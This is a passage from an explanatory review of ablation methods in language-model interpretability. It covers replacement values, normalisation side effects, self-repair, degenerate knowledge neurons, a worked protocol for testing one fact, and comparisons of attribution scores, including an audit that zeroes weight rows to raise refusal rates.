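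Li and Janson's optimal constant a* minimises the average loss over a dataset, where the loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions move from the original ones. Zero, the average, resampling and the optimal constant all use a value that does not depend on the current prompt, so they all delete everything the component carried about it. The optimal constant can't do more damage than the others on the same dataset. Zero and the average are constants too, and the loss from resampling is an average over the losses of many constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. They conclude that any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

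They measured this on GPT-2 Small with prompts in which the model has to work out who receives an object. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time, rather than single neurons.

| Replacement | Damage with the optimal constant, as a share of the damage with this replacement (median) | Rank correlation with the matched-prompt results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
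| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Average over matched prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as substituting the optimal constant. The order of the components also changed, so the choice of replacement affects which ones look important. But some of the extra damage may not be an artefact. Every prompt in this dataset calls for a name, and the optimal constant can preserve a signal that a name comes next, while zeroing removes it. Li and Janson count the damage from losing this signal as spoofing, but someone studying how the model produces names would count the signal as part of the component's function.

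The same issue makes the choice of dataset critical when testing a single fact. If the dataset contains only different wordings of the question about Ireland's capital, a constant activation can encode the fact. The table gives invented activations for two neurons.

| Activation | Neuron that responds to Ireland | Neuron that responds to capitals |
|---|---|---|
| On the Ireland prompt | 6 | 4 |
| Average over wordings about Ireland's capital | 6 | 4 |
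| Average over prompts about many capitals | 0.1 | 4 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Replacing the neurons' activations with their average over the Ireland wordings changes nothing, so both neurons would look irrelevant. Averaging over questions about many capitals removes only the signal for Ireland, while averaging over ordinary text removes both signals. The optimal constant has the same problem, since on a dataset of Ireland wordings it would be whatever value best preserves "Dublin". The dataset therefore has to vary in whatever one wants to remove the effect of.

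Finding the optimal constant also takes more computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a typical procedure that starts from the average, adjusts the value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, and stops early if the loss on separate prompts stops improving. For one MLP neuron at one token position, the constant is a single number, so trying a few dozen values would probably be enough. For a large set of neurons, the constants have to be optimised together.

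Li and Janson also studied facts, but by layer. For causal tracing in GPT-2-XL, they replaced the subject's token embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding the usual random noise. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The constant lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 8.7%. Noise lowered it only to 12.3%, presumably because it leaves some information about the subject in place. Recovery was also more concentrated in particular layers with the constant than with noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was only 1.7%, against 7.0% with noise.

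### Damage from unnatural activations

How unusual a value of zero is depends on the part of the model. An MLP neuron's activation is often close to zero, so zeroing a single neuron that responds to few texts puts it in a common state. An attention head's output, by contrast, is a long vector that may never be close to zero. Even if zero is normal for each neuron separately, zeroing thousands of neurons in a layer at once may put the layer in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Sufficiency tests are the most likely to have this problem, because they replace nearly everything.

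Normalisation is a simple example of how an ablation can have side effects unrelated to a component's role. The model divides the final residual stream by a scale S before it computes the logits. Removing a component often shortens the stream, which lowers the scale to S′ and raises all the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the following for an attention head with no attention or MLP layers after it:

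change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% shift in scale has hidden more than half of the direct effect.

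Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero-ablation. Zeroing another head in the last layer could raise the correct token's logit although the head was supporting that token. Anyone who looked only at the ablation result would conclude that the head worked against the answer. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero-ablation or keeping the scale fixed during the ablation. A single neuron usually shifts the scale much less than a head does, but it also contributes less, so the relative error may not be smaller.

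### How far the verdict depends on the method

Miller and colleagues examined how such choices affect the faithfulness score of a complete circuit. Their main case was a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 Small for the same task of identifying who receives an object. When Wang and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

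Miller and colleagues varied one choice at a time. Replacing averages with activations from random prompts lowered the score, significantly when they ablated whole components. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also lowered it. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and with specified positions the median was well over 100%. This is awkward because that version arguably matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely. The score also rose when they used more prompts to compute the averages, and when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. A hand-picked circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays was similarly sensitive to such choices, which is more relevant here because that task involves recalling facts.

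A faithfulness score above 100% means that the chosen parts alone favour the answer more strongly than the full model does, probably because the ablation removed parts that work against that answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48 (348%), where 1 would be ideal. Such a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour but doesn't match its strength in the full model.

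Test results also depend on which connections are kept with a chosen component. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same circuits in two ways, and measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all of a selected component's outgoing connections than when they kept only the selected ones. Ablation tests of neurons usually keep or remove all of a neuron's outgoing connections together, so they can't show which of its effects matter.

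Miller and colleagues do not think one kind of ablation is always right. Their example is a tiny transformer that researchers built to compute the proportion of x's among the preceding characters, so its mechanism is known exactly. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing it destroys the computation, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model and one other, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to run the algorithms and to decide which connections were correct.

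In Li and Janson's experiments, Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit looked either poor or close to the best possible, depending on what replaced the rest of the model. When the replacement values came from averages, resampling or matched prompts, an algorithm found circuits with fewer connections that did 84% to 85% less damage than the hand-built one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage.

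One response is to require that a circuit pass for a whole range of replacements. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with mathematical proofs instead of samples. Let f(x) be the full model's output and f_C(x | α) the output when everything outside circuit C has the activations α. The circuit is robust to patching if

‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

for each reference input x and for every α that the model can produce on inputs from a continuous region. To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full model. The full model receives any input z from the region and supplies the activations outside the circuit, while the copy receives x. A verification program then computes bounds on the difference in outputs for all z at once.

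Such a proof covers infinitely many replacements, which no number of test runs can do. So far, Hadad and colleagues have applied it only to image-recognition networks of the kind used to test verification programs, which are far smaller than current language models. Applying it to text would also require defining the region in terms of embeddings or activations and deciding which of those are realistic, because prompts change by whole tokens and not by arbitrarily small amounts as images can. The guarantee also depends on the region, so it only reduces the arbitrariness of the replacement.

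### Why a harmless ablation does not show irrelevance

If the model still answers "Dublin" after a neuron is ablated, the neuron may be irrelevant, or the rest of the model may have compensated for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, an early study of such compensation, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated whole attention and MLP layers by substituting activations from 15 other prompts.

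McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with the total effect of ablating that layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. They found two kinds of compensation in the later layers. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than it had before the ablation, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often reduce the top answer's logit, also reduced it less.

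In the middle layers, the two reactions together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit of "Dublin", which leads the next token by 1. Removing the layer would change the model's answer if nothing compensated, but with 70% compensation the logit falls by only 0.6 and "Dublin" stays on top.

Ablating a component hides something it really did if a later component takes over its job, but hides little if a later component stops cancelling it. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component lowers the logit by 0.3x, which is its net contribution in the intact model. Its direct effect, x, overstates that contribution.

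Rushing and Nanda then looked for compensation at a finer scale and on general text by resampling single attention heads in several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Ablating many of the later-layer heads led to some compensation on average, but the amount varied between tokens. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others the correct token became more likely than before the ablation. The researchers roughly estimate that the change in normalisation alone offset about 30% of a head's direct effect.

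Part of the compensation came from a few MLP neurons. After ablating one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so it would be difficult to make a fixed list of backup neurons and remove them in advance.

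More recent work suggests that cancellation is normal in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. If two layers add unrelated things, the cosine similarity of their outputs should be about zero. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it, so reducing a layer's output would also reduce the correction.

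They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, which many ablation studies use, so the size of compensation in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to its size in newer models. These three studies also ablated heads and layers or varied a layer's whole output. None of them removed an individual MLP neuron and measured how the rest of the model responded.

### Several sets that can each carry the fact

Knowledge neurons can also stand in for one another. In their 2023 paper on multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, Chen and colleagues describe a fact with ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 has little effect, but suppressing all five makes the answer much less likely. Chen and colleagues call such neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. Each neuron may also matter for other facts, so they are not necessarily spare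 copies.

Testing every subset of a group of ten neurons would take about a thousand ablations, so the algorithm looks only for pairs. It first suppresses each neuron separately and keeps those whose suppression lowers the probability by less than a low threshold. Then it suppresses the kept neurons two at a time and records a pair if the probability drops by more than a high threshold. For ten neurons, this takes at most 55 ablations.

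*Cracking Factual Knowledge* drops the restriction to pairs. Chen and colleagues group a fact's knowledge neurons by the strength of the weights that connect them, and keep each group that can express the fact on its own. They then suppress some or all of these groups and measure the relative drop in the answer's probability. The results for GPT-2 were as follows.

| Method of finding the groups | Average drop, some groups suppressed | Average drop, all groups suppressed |
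|---|---|---|
| Connection strength | 9.3% | 55.6% |
| K-means clustering | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| The 2023 search for pairs | −0.8% | 0.9% |

The contrast in the top row is expected if any one group is enough. The pairs from the 2023 algorithm did much worse. Suppressing both neurons of a pair hardly changed the probability, which is odd because the algorithm was designed to keep only pairs with a large joint effect. The earlier threshold may have been very low, or the pairs may not carry over to the new model and data.

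A small partial drop and a large full drop don't prove that groups can replace each other. Suppose a model gives "Dublin" log-odds of 6, a probability of nearly 100%, and each of four groups independently adds 2 to the log-odds. Removing one, two, three or four groups then lowers the log-odds by 2, 4, 6 or 8, but lowers the probability by 2%, 12%, 50% or 88%. The average drop from partial removal is about 20%, so the groups look degenerate even though none makes up for the loss of another.

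This probably isn't the main explanation for GPT-2, which is rarely that certain about facts. Even the much larger GPT-2-XL gave the correct answer an average probability of only 30.6% in Li and Janson's experiment, on facts it gets right. Newer models are often more certain, and for them probabilities could easily create the appearance of degeneracy. A better measure of whether groups A and B can replace each other is the interaction in log-odds:

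interaction = effect of removing A and B together − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

where each effect is the fall in log-odds. It is zero if the groups contribute independently, and positive if each can make up for the loss of the other.

Testing neurons one at a time can also make a set of neurons look more important than it is. Hadad and colleagues construct a small logical circuit in which this happens. It uses XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the output is the XOR of all three. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any one component makes some outputs wrong, which suggests that all three are needed. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves the output unchanged. In a language model, a neuron that supports "Dublin" and another that counteracts it could cancel each other in much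 the same way.

### A worked protocol for one fact

These precautions can be combined in a single experiment. The example below again uses Ireland's capital, and its numbers are invented.

1. **Prepare the prompts.** Write 20 wordings of the question, and a version of each for 30 other countries. Check that the model gives the right answers. Run the attribution method on ten of the Ireland wordings and set the other ten aside for testing. Suppose the method selects five neurons, a to e.

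2. **Fix the measures and the replacement in advance.** The main measure is the fall in log-odds, reported with the probability and the top answer. The replacement is each neuron's average activation on the same wording for other countries. This removes what is particular to Ireland and keeps what all questions about capitals share. Repeat the experiment with zero and with a single matched prompt. If the results differ, they concern different roles of the neurons, and should be reported separately.

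3. **Ablate the whole set on the ten new wordings.** Suppose the average log-odds fall from 2.0 to −0.5, which corresponds to a fall in probability from 0.88 to 0.38.

4. **Compare with matched controls.** Draw 199 random sets of five neurons from the same layers, choosing neurons whose replacement changes the residual stream by a similar amount. If no control set lowers the log-odds by 2.5 or more, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

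5. **Test specificity.** Ablate the same neurons on questions about other capitals, on other facts about Ireland and on ordinary text. For a question about France, the averages should leave out France. If "Paris" suffers as much as "Dublin", the neurons probably help with capitals in general. If the model also loses Ireland's currency, they may carry information about Ireland that many facts depend on. If perplexity on ordinary text rises much more than it does for the control sets, the damage is too general to reveal anything about the fact.

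6. **Ablate the neurons one at a time.** Suppose the log-odds fall by 0.9 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.1 for c, 0.4 for d and 0 for e, while 95% of matched single neurons have an effect below 0.15. On this evidence alone, only a and d matter.

7. **Ablate them in groups.** Removing b and c together lowers the log-odds by 1.2, so their interaction is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. Each makes up for the loss of the other, and together they matter more than a. The effects of a, d and the pair add up to 2.5, the effect of the whole set, so there is no sign of further interactions. Five neurons have only 31 non-empty subsets, and one can test them all. Fifty neurons have 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ subsets, so a larger set has to be divided into groups first.

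8. **Test sufficiency.** Keep the five neurons and replace all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. Compare the log-odds with those of a run that replaces the five as well, and with runs that keep a matched random set instead. If the answer disappears, the five neurons are not sufficient, even though the answer depended on them in step 3.

The group tests can only find substitutes that the attribution method has already listed. If the method had selected b but missed c, b would have looked irrelevant in every combination. Researchers can look for missing partners by ablating b, running the attribution method again on the altered model, and checking which neurons' scores have risen. McGrath and colleagues similarly compared layers before and after an ablation. These neurons are candidates to test together with b on wordings that neither run used.

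## Which scores find the neurons that matter when removed

Researchers can also use ablation to compare scoring methods. If several methods each choose ten neurons for "Dublin", the method whose neurons cause the most damage when removed is the most likely to have found neurons that matter. The reverse test removes the neurons each method ranks lowest, which should cause as little damage as possible. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

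### Removing rows from both ends of a ranking

Researchers at the company Lexsi Labs ran both tests on seven rankings and five models in the preprint *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They ranked rows of weight matrices instead of MLP neurons. A row holds the weights that produce one number in a matrix's output, and removing it means setting those weights to zero.

Some rows are closely related to MLP neurons. In a gated MLP, which Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, break down into single neurons, the activation of neuron i is

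nᵢ = σ(x · gᵢ) · (x · uᵢ)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that gives 0 for an input of 0. Each set of weights is one row, and zeroing either makes nᵢ zero, so every MLP neuron appears twice in the ranking. These rows make up two-thirds of the 1,376,256 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The rest belong to attention or to the MLP's output matrix. A row of the output matrix combines contributions from all the neurons in the layer, so removing it doesn't remove any particular neuron.

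The seven rankings were:

- **Random:** a random order, with results averaged over three draws.
- **Magnitude:** the average absolute weight in the row.
- **Wanda:** the sum of the absolute weights, each multiplied by the typical size of its input.
- **Mean activation:** the average absolute value of the row's output.
- **Integrated gradients:** 16 steps, starting from zero.
- **LRP:** relevance propagation, in a version adapted to attention.
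- **Consensus:** the average of a row's positions in the integrated-gradients and LRP rankings.

The methods that need text used 128 short Wikipedia passages. Integrated gradients and LRP scored each row's effect on predicting the next token in these passages, and the researchers then measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. The second column is the Spearman correlation between the rankings from 8 passages and those from all 128.

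| Ranking | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without the highest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

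Removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients and LRP harmed the model far less than removing those chosen by the simpler rankings. But even the best result had a perplexity six times that of the intact model, so no method found a set of 30% of the rows that could be removed without harm.

Mean activation ranked rows more steadily than LRP or integrated gradients, but many of the rows it ranked lowest were very important to the model. A steady ranking can therefore be wrong, as the activation baseline in BERT also suggested. Instability isn't a good sign either, since integrated gradients was steadier than LRP and removing its lowest-ranked rows did less damage, both here and in Qwen3-8B, the other model in which the researchers measured stability.

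The last column doesn't help much in choosing a method. A model that gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Every result in the column is higher, so even removing neurons at random broke the model completely, and differences in perplexity between broken models hardly measure how important the removed neurons were.

Smaller removals are more informative. Removing a random 5% of rows gave a perplexity of 101, while removing the highest-ranked 5% gave 21,800 when ranking by magnitude and 38,100 when ranking by Wanda. Ranking by mean activation did as much damage as the attribution methods, with a perplexity of 715,000 compared with 611,000 for LRP and 653,000 for integrated gradients. Mean activation and the attribution methods also did similar damage in the two smaller Llama models. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, mean activation did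 much less damage than the attribution methods, but still enough to ruin both models.

Mean activation can therefore find rows that matter, even though it is poor at finding rows that don't. A row with large outputs will often affect the model's predictions, but a row with small outputs can also matter if later layers respond strongly to it. Only a score that accounts for those later layers can identify such a row.

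### How far the result depends on the measure and the model

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing the 10% of rows that LRP ranked lowest gave a much lower perplexity than removing 10% at random (219 compared with 40,100), but accuracy was nearly as low. Average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 0.671 in the intact model to 0.325 with LRP and 0.313 with random removal, but only to 0.584 with integrated gradients. LRP did much better in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy after removing 10% of rows was 0.553, close to the 0.589 of integrated gradients.

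In all five models, removing 30% of rows by either attribution method gave lower perplexity than removing them by the simpler rankings. LRP did better than integrated gradients in the two smallest models and worse in the other three. In Gemma-3-12B, the simpler rankings did better when fewer rows were removed. Removing the lowest-ranked 10% by mean activation or Wanda left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while LRP raised it to 36.3 and integrated gradients to 57.1. At 15%, the attribution methods gave lower perplexity than the simpler rankings.

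Chance variation can also be large. For the random ranking, removing the lowest 5% and removing the highest 5% both amount to removing a random 5%. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, one gave a perplexity of 5,647 and the other 101. Perhaps a few rows are so important that the result depends mostly on whether a draw includes one of them. A difference like the one between 98 and 66 in the table may therefore mean little.

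### Right rows or right layers

The attribution methods gave higher scores to rows in early and middle layers, while magnitude and Wanda favoured rows in late layers. An attribution method might therefore do well only because it spares the layers that matter most. To check this, the researchers counted how many rows each method removed from each layer, then removed the same number of randomly chosen rows from each layer.

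| Perplexity without 30% of rows | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, its own rows | 97.8 | 229 |
| Integrated gradients, random rows in the same layers | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| LRP, its own rows | 830 | 724 |
| LRP, random rows in the same layers | 459 | 649 |

Integrated gradients did much better than its control, so it was choosing the right rows within layers. LRP did slightly worse than its control, so its large advantage over fully random removal came from how many rows it took from each layer, not which ones. *Faithfulness to Refusal* does not highlight this because it compares these controls with the consensus ranking instead of with the method each one copies.

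The consensus ranking, which averages the ranks from LRP and integrated gradients, had the lowest perplexity with 30% of rows removed in four of the five models. The researchers expected averaging to cancel some errors because the two methods would fail on different rows. But averaging LRP's ranks with a shuffled, uninformative copy of the integrated-gradients ranks also lowered perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 830 to 119. Most of the improvement over LRP alone therefore doesn't require a second informative method. The consensus ranking can also do worse than either method alone. In LLaMA-3.2-3B with 10% of rows removed, its perplexity was 257, compared with 34 for LRP and 26 for integrated gradients.

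The researchers also removed only the rows that LRP placed in the lowest 30% and integrated gradients did not. Perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B was 28, well below the consensus result of 66, and the researchers conclude that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal than rows on which they agree. But the two sets probably differ in size. The methods' lists had a Jaccard index of about 0.49, so the rows only LRP chose made up about 10% of all rows, unless the researchers added more. Removing 10% of rows by the consensus ranking gave a perplexity of 16.

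### Different rows that produce the same refusals

The second half of the audit tests whether the scores can find the rows behind one behaviour. The researchers took chat models that complied with many harmful requests and tried to make them refuse by zeroing rows. They measured a model's tendency to refuse as the gap between the logits of first words such as "Unfortunately" and those such as "Sure". They then looked for rows that pushed the model more strongly towards complying on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones, and lowered the scores of rows that matter for ordinary text.

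LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused 49% of hateful requests. Zeroing the 2% of rows chosen by LRP raised this to 82%, and zeroing the 0.5% chosen by integrated gradients raised it to 84%. The model still refused fewer than 2% of the matched harmless requests. Zeroing random rows lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests to 38%, and zeroing rows chosen by mean activation lowered it to 12%.

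LRP passed the layer-matched control here. When the researchers rescored its edit alongside the controls, the model refused 81% of hateful requests, compared with an average of 27% for three random sets from the same layers. For medical requests, the figures were 77% and 0.3%. However, that edit removed 10% of rows and left the model unable to solve any of the school mathematics test problems.

The two methods achieved this with mostly different rows, so the low overlap between their lists is not evidence that either method failed. Across four models and five kinds of harmful request, the top 1% of rows under LRP and the top 1% under integrated gradients had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.06, which means the two lists shared about 6% to 11% of their rows. Random lists would have an index of about 0.005.

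*Faithfulness to Refusal* explains this by saying that refusal lies in a redundant subspace, but the rows need not be spare copies of one another. Removing either set changed the behaviour, as removing either neuron does in the toy network with output a · b. In the network with output min(1, a + b), where the neurons are spare copies, removing one changes nothing. Complying with a request may depend on many rows, which would give many ways to disrupt it.

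The paper also calls a set of rows "sufficient" if zeroing it produces the intended effect, but does not test sufficiency in the usual sense. It also does not claim that the rows are necessary, meaning that no other set would give the same effect, and the low overlap makes it unlikely that they are.

The evidence about knowledge neurons is indirect, because the researchers tested models on predicting Wikipedia text and refusing requests, not on recalling single facts. They ran most evaluations once, and applied the layer-matched refusal control only to LRP in one model. The edits for hateful requests also made LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse more harmless requests that merely sound harmful, from about 30% to about 80% of a separate test set.

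### Eight scores on factual questions

Yu and Ananiadou compared scores on facts and single MLP neurons. They took questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept those where the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens and ranked above every other word of its type, which left 1,350 questions for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question, they used each method to choose ten neurons, set those neurons' weights to zero and ran the model again.

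The table shows the average probability of the correct answer. The last column is the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which an answer in first place counts as 1, one in second place as 1/2, and so on. "Rank" in the first column is the answer's position when the vocabulary is ordered by how much the neuron's output vector raises each word's logit.

| Score used to choose ten neurons | GPT2-large, probability | Llama-7B, probability | Llama-7B, reciprocal rank |
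|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% | 0.551 |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% | 0.312 |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% | 0.339 |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% | 0.345 |
| Activation size divided by rank | 4.0% | 13.0% | 0.389 |
| 1 divided by rank | 5.8% | 18.1% | 0.493 |
| Length of the output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% | 0.549 |
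| Activation size times that length | 8.1% | 22.6% | 0.523 |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% | 0.529 |

Removing only ten well-chosen neurons cut the answer's probability by more than half. In both models, the probability fell when the neurons were chosen by any of the five scores that take into account which word a neuron promotes. It stayed almost unchanged or rose when they were chosen by the other three scores, which measure only size. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that some very active neurons support words that compete with the correct answer, so removing them makes the correct answer more likely.

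In Llama-7B, removing the most active neurons raised the average probability but lowered the average reciprocal rank, so some answers must have become more likely while others dropped in rank. Whether these neurons support the answer therefore depends on the measure. The top three scores differ by only 0.3 percentage points in GPT2-large and 1.6 in Llama-7B, so their order is less certain than their lead over the size-based scores.

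These results don't contradict the audit, in which the rows with the highest mean activation were clearly important. The audit removed 5% of all rows, nearly 69,000, and measured damage to text in general, while Yu and Ananiadou removed ten neurons and measured the effect on one answer. A neuron can be very active and useful for many predictions without favouring "Dublin" over other words.

The table does not include random neurons, which Yu and Ananiadou report only for larger removals. Removing the top 200 attention neurons (the analogous units inside attention heads) and the top 100 MLP neurons lowered the answer's probability by over 99% in both models. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.14%. However, the random neurons were not matched to the top neurons for activation or layer.

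The damage was probably not specific to single facts either. On average, 14% of the 300 highest-scoring value neurons in Llama-7B, and 28% in GPT2-large, were in the top 300 for more than half the questions of a given type. One neuron in layer 29 of GPT2-large promotes "Ireland" along with Chile, Finland, Norway and several other countries. Removing it could make the model less likely to answer "Ireland" without revealing anything about how the model stores a fact about Ireland.

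The best scores measure only direct contributions, so they can miss query neurons, which affect the answer indirectly. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the 1,000 early MLP neurons that their query score selected for each question, the answer's probability fell by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons. Many important neurons are therefore missing from the lists that the eight scores produce. Yu and Ananiadou did not include integrated gradients or any other gradient-based score in the comparison.

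### A prediction that survives without its neurons

*Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* tests Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients on three small models that the researchers fine-tuned to classify texts. In the first test, they kept only the highest-scoring MLP neuron for each prediction and set the other MLP neurons to zero. In the second, they zeroed the 100 highest-scoring neurons and kept the rest. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

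| Model and task | One neuron kept, by score | One neuron kept, random | 100 removed, by score | 100 removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m, checking claims | 88.0 | 87.0 | 67.8 | 99.9 |
| OPT-125m, common-sense questions | 81.9 | 81.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-410m, checking claims | 77.6 | 77.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Pythia-410m, common-sense questions | 65.3 | 65.3 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| BLOOM-560m, checking claims | 70.6 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 99.8 |
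| BLOOM-560m, common-sense questions | 76.0 | 75.9 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

OPT-125m gives the same verdict on 88% of claims when it keeps only one of the MLP neurons under study. Keeping a random neuron instead works almost as well, so the chosen neuron is very unlikely to be responsible. The predictions barely depend on these neurons because the model can still use attention, the residual stream and any layers outside the test. The researchers conclude that much of the knowledge these models use is not in MLP neurons.

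The classification task may also partly explain why predictions survive the ablation. Suppose a model labels 85% of claims as false. If the ablation makes it label every claim as false, 85% of its predictions stay the same, even though it can no longer tell claims apart. A model that has to produce "Dublin" from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is less likely to be right by defaulting to one answer.

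The faithfulness formula corrects for this. A random neuron contributes very little, so the random column can stand in for the result with everything ablated. For OPT-125m on claims, that gives

(88.0 − 87.0) / (100 − 87.0) = 0.08

The top neuron ranked by integrated gradients scores 0.03 on this measure for BLOOM-560m and slightly below zero for Pythia-410m, so it is nowhere near sufficient by this measure. Integrated gradients may still have ranked the neurons correctly, because one neuron is a very small set.

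Integrated gradients looks better in the removal test, but only for some models and tasks. Removing the 100 neurons it ranked highest changed about a third of the verdicts on claims in OPT-125m and BLOOM-560m, and about 5% of predictions on an inference task in the same models. It changed almost nothing in Pythia-410m or on the common-sense questions. On claims, integrated gradients also did better than choosing neurons through the most influential training examples. Removing those neurons changed at most 11% of verdicts in any model.

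### Small sets of neurons for grammar

A few MLP neurons can be enough with a larger set and a different behaviour. Arora and colleagues used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to predict "have" or "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences and ran the ablations on 40 other pairs.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four patterns. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, although it takes more computation. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the sets may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons. They also left attention intact, so the result does not show that 200 neurons can choose the verb on their own.

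The choice of unit mattered more than the choice of score. When Arora and colleagues scored the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead of its neurons, they needed about 100 times as many units. A method can therefore look poor because it is scoring the wrong units.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small sets of neurons without choosing the behaviours in advance. They scored the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ten million texts with gradient times activation, ignoring the sign, and kept the top five in each layer for every text. They put neurons that appeared together more often than expected into candidate groups of up to 128, then tested the groups on another ten million texts.

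They measured how far an ablation changed the next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes:

KL = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the original probability of token w, q(w) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A group had to pass three tests on a text:

1. Zeroing the group gives a KL of at least 0.7, so the prediction depends on it.
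2. Zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers gives a KL of at most 0.2, so the group is sufficient within those layers.
3. Zeroing the group together with those other neurons gives a KL of at least 0.7, so the prediction depends on the layers.

The second and third tests left intact a few neurons that rank highly on more than a fifth of all texts. The third test rules out the problem with the single surviving neuron in OPT-125m.

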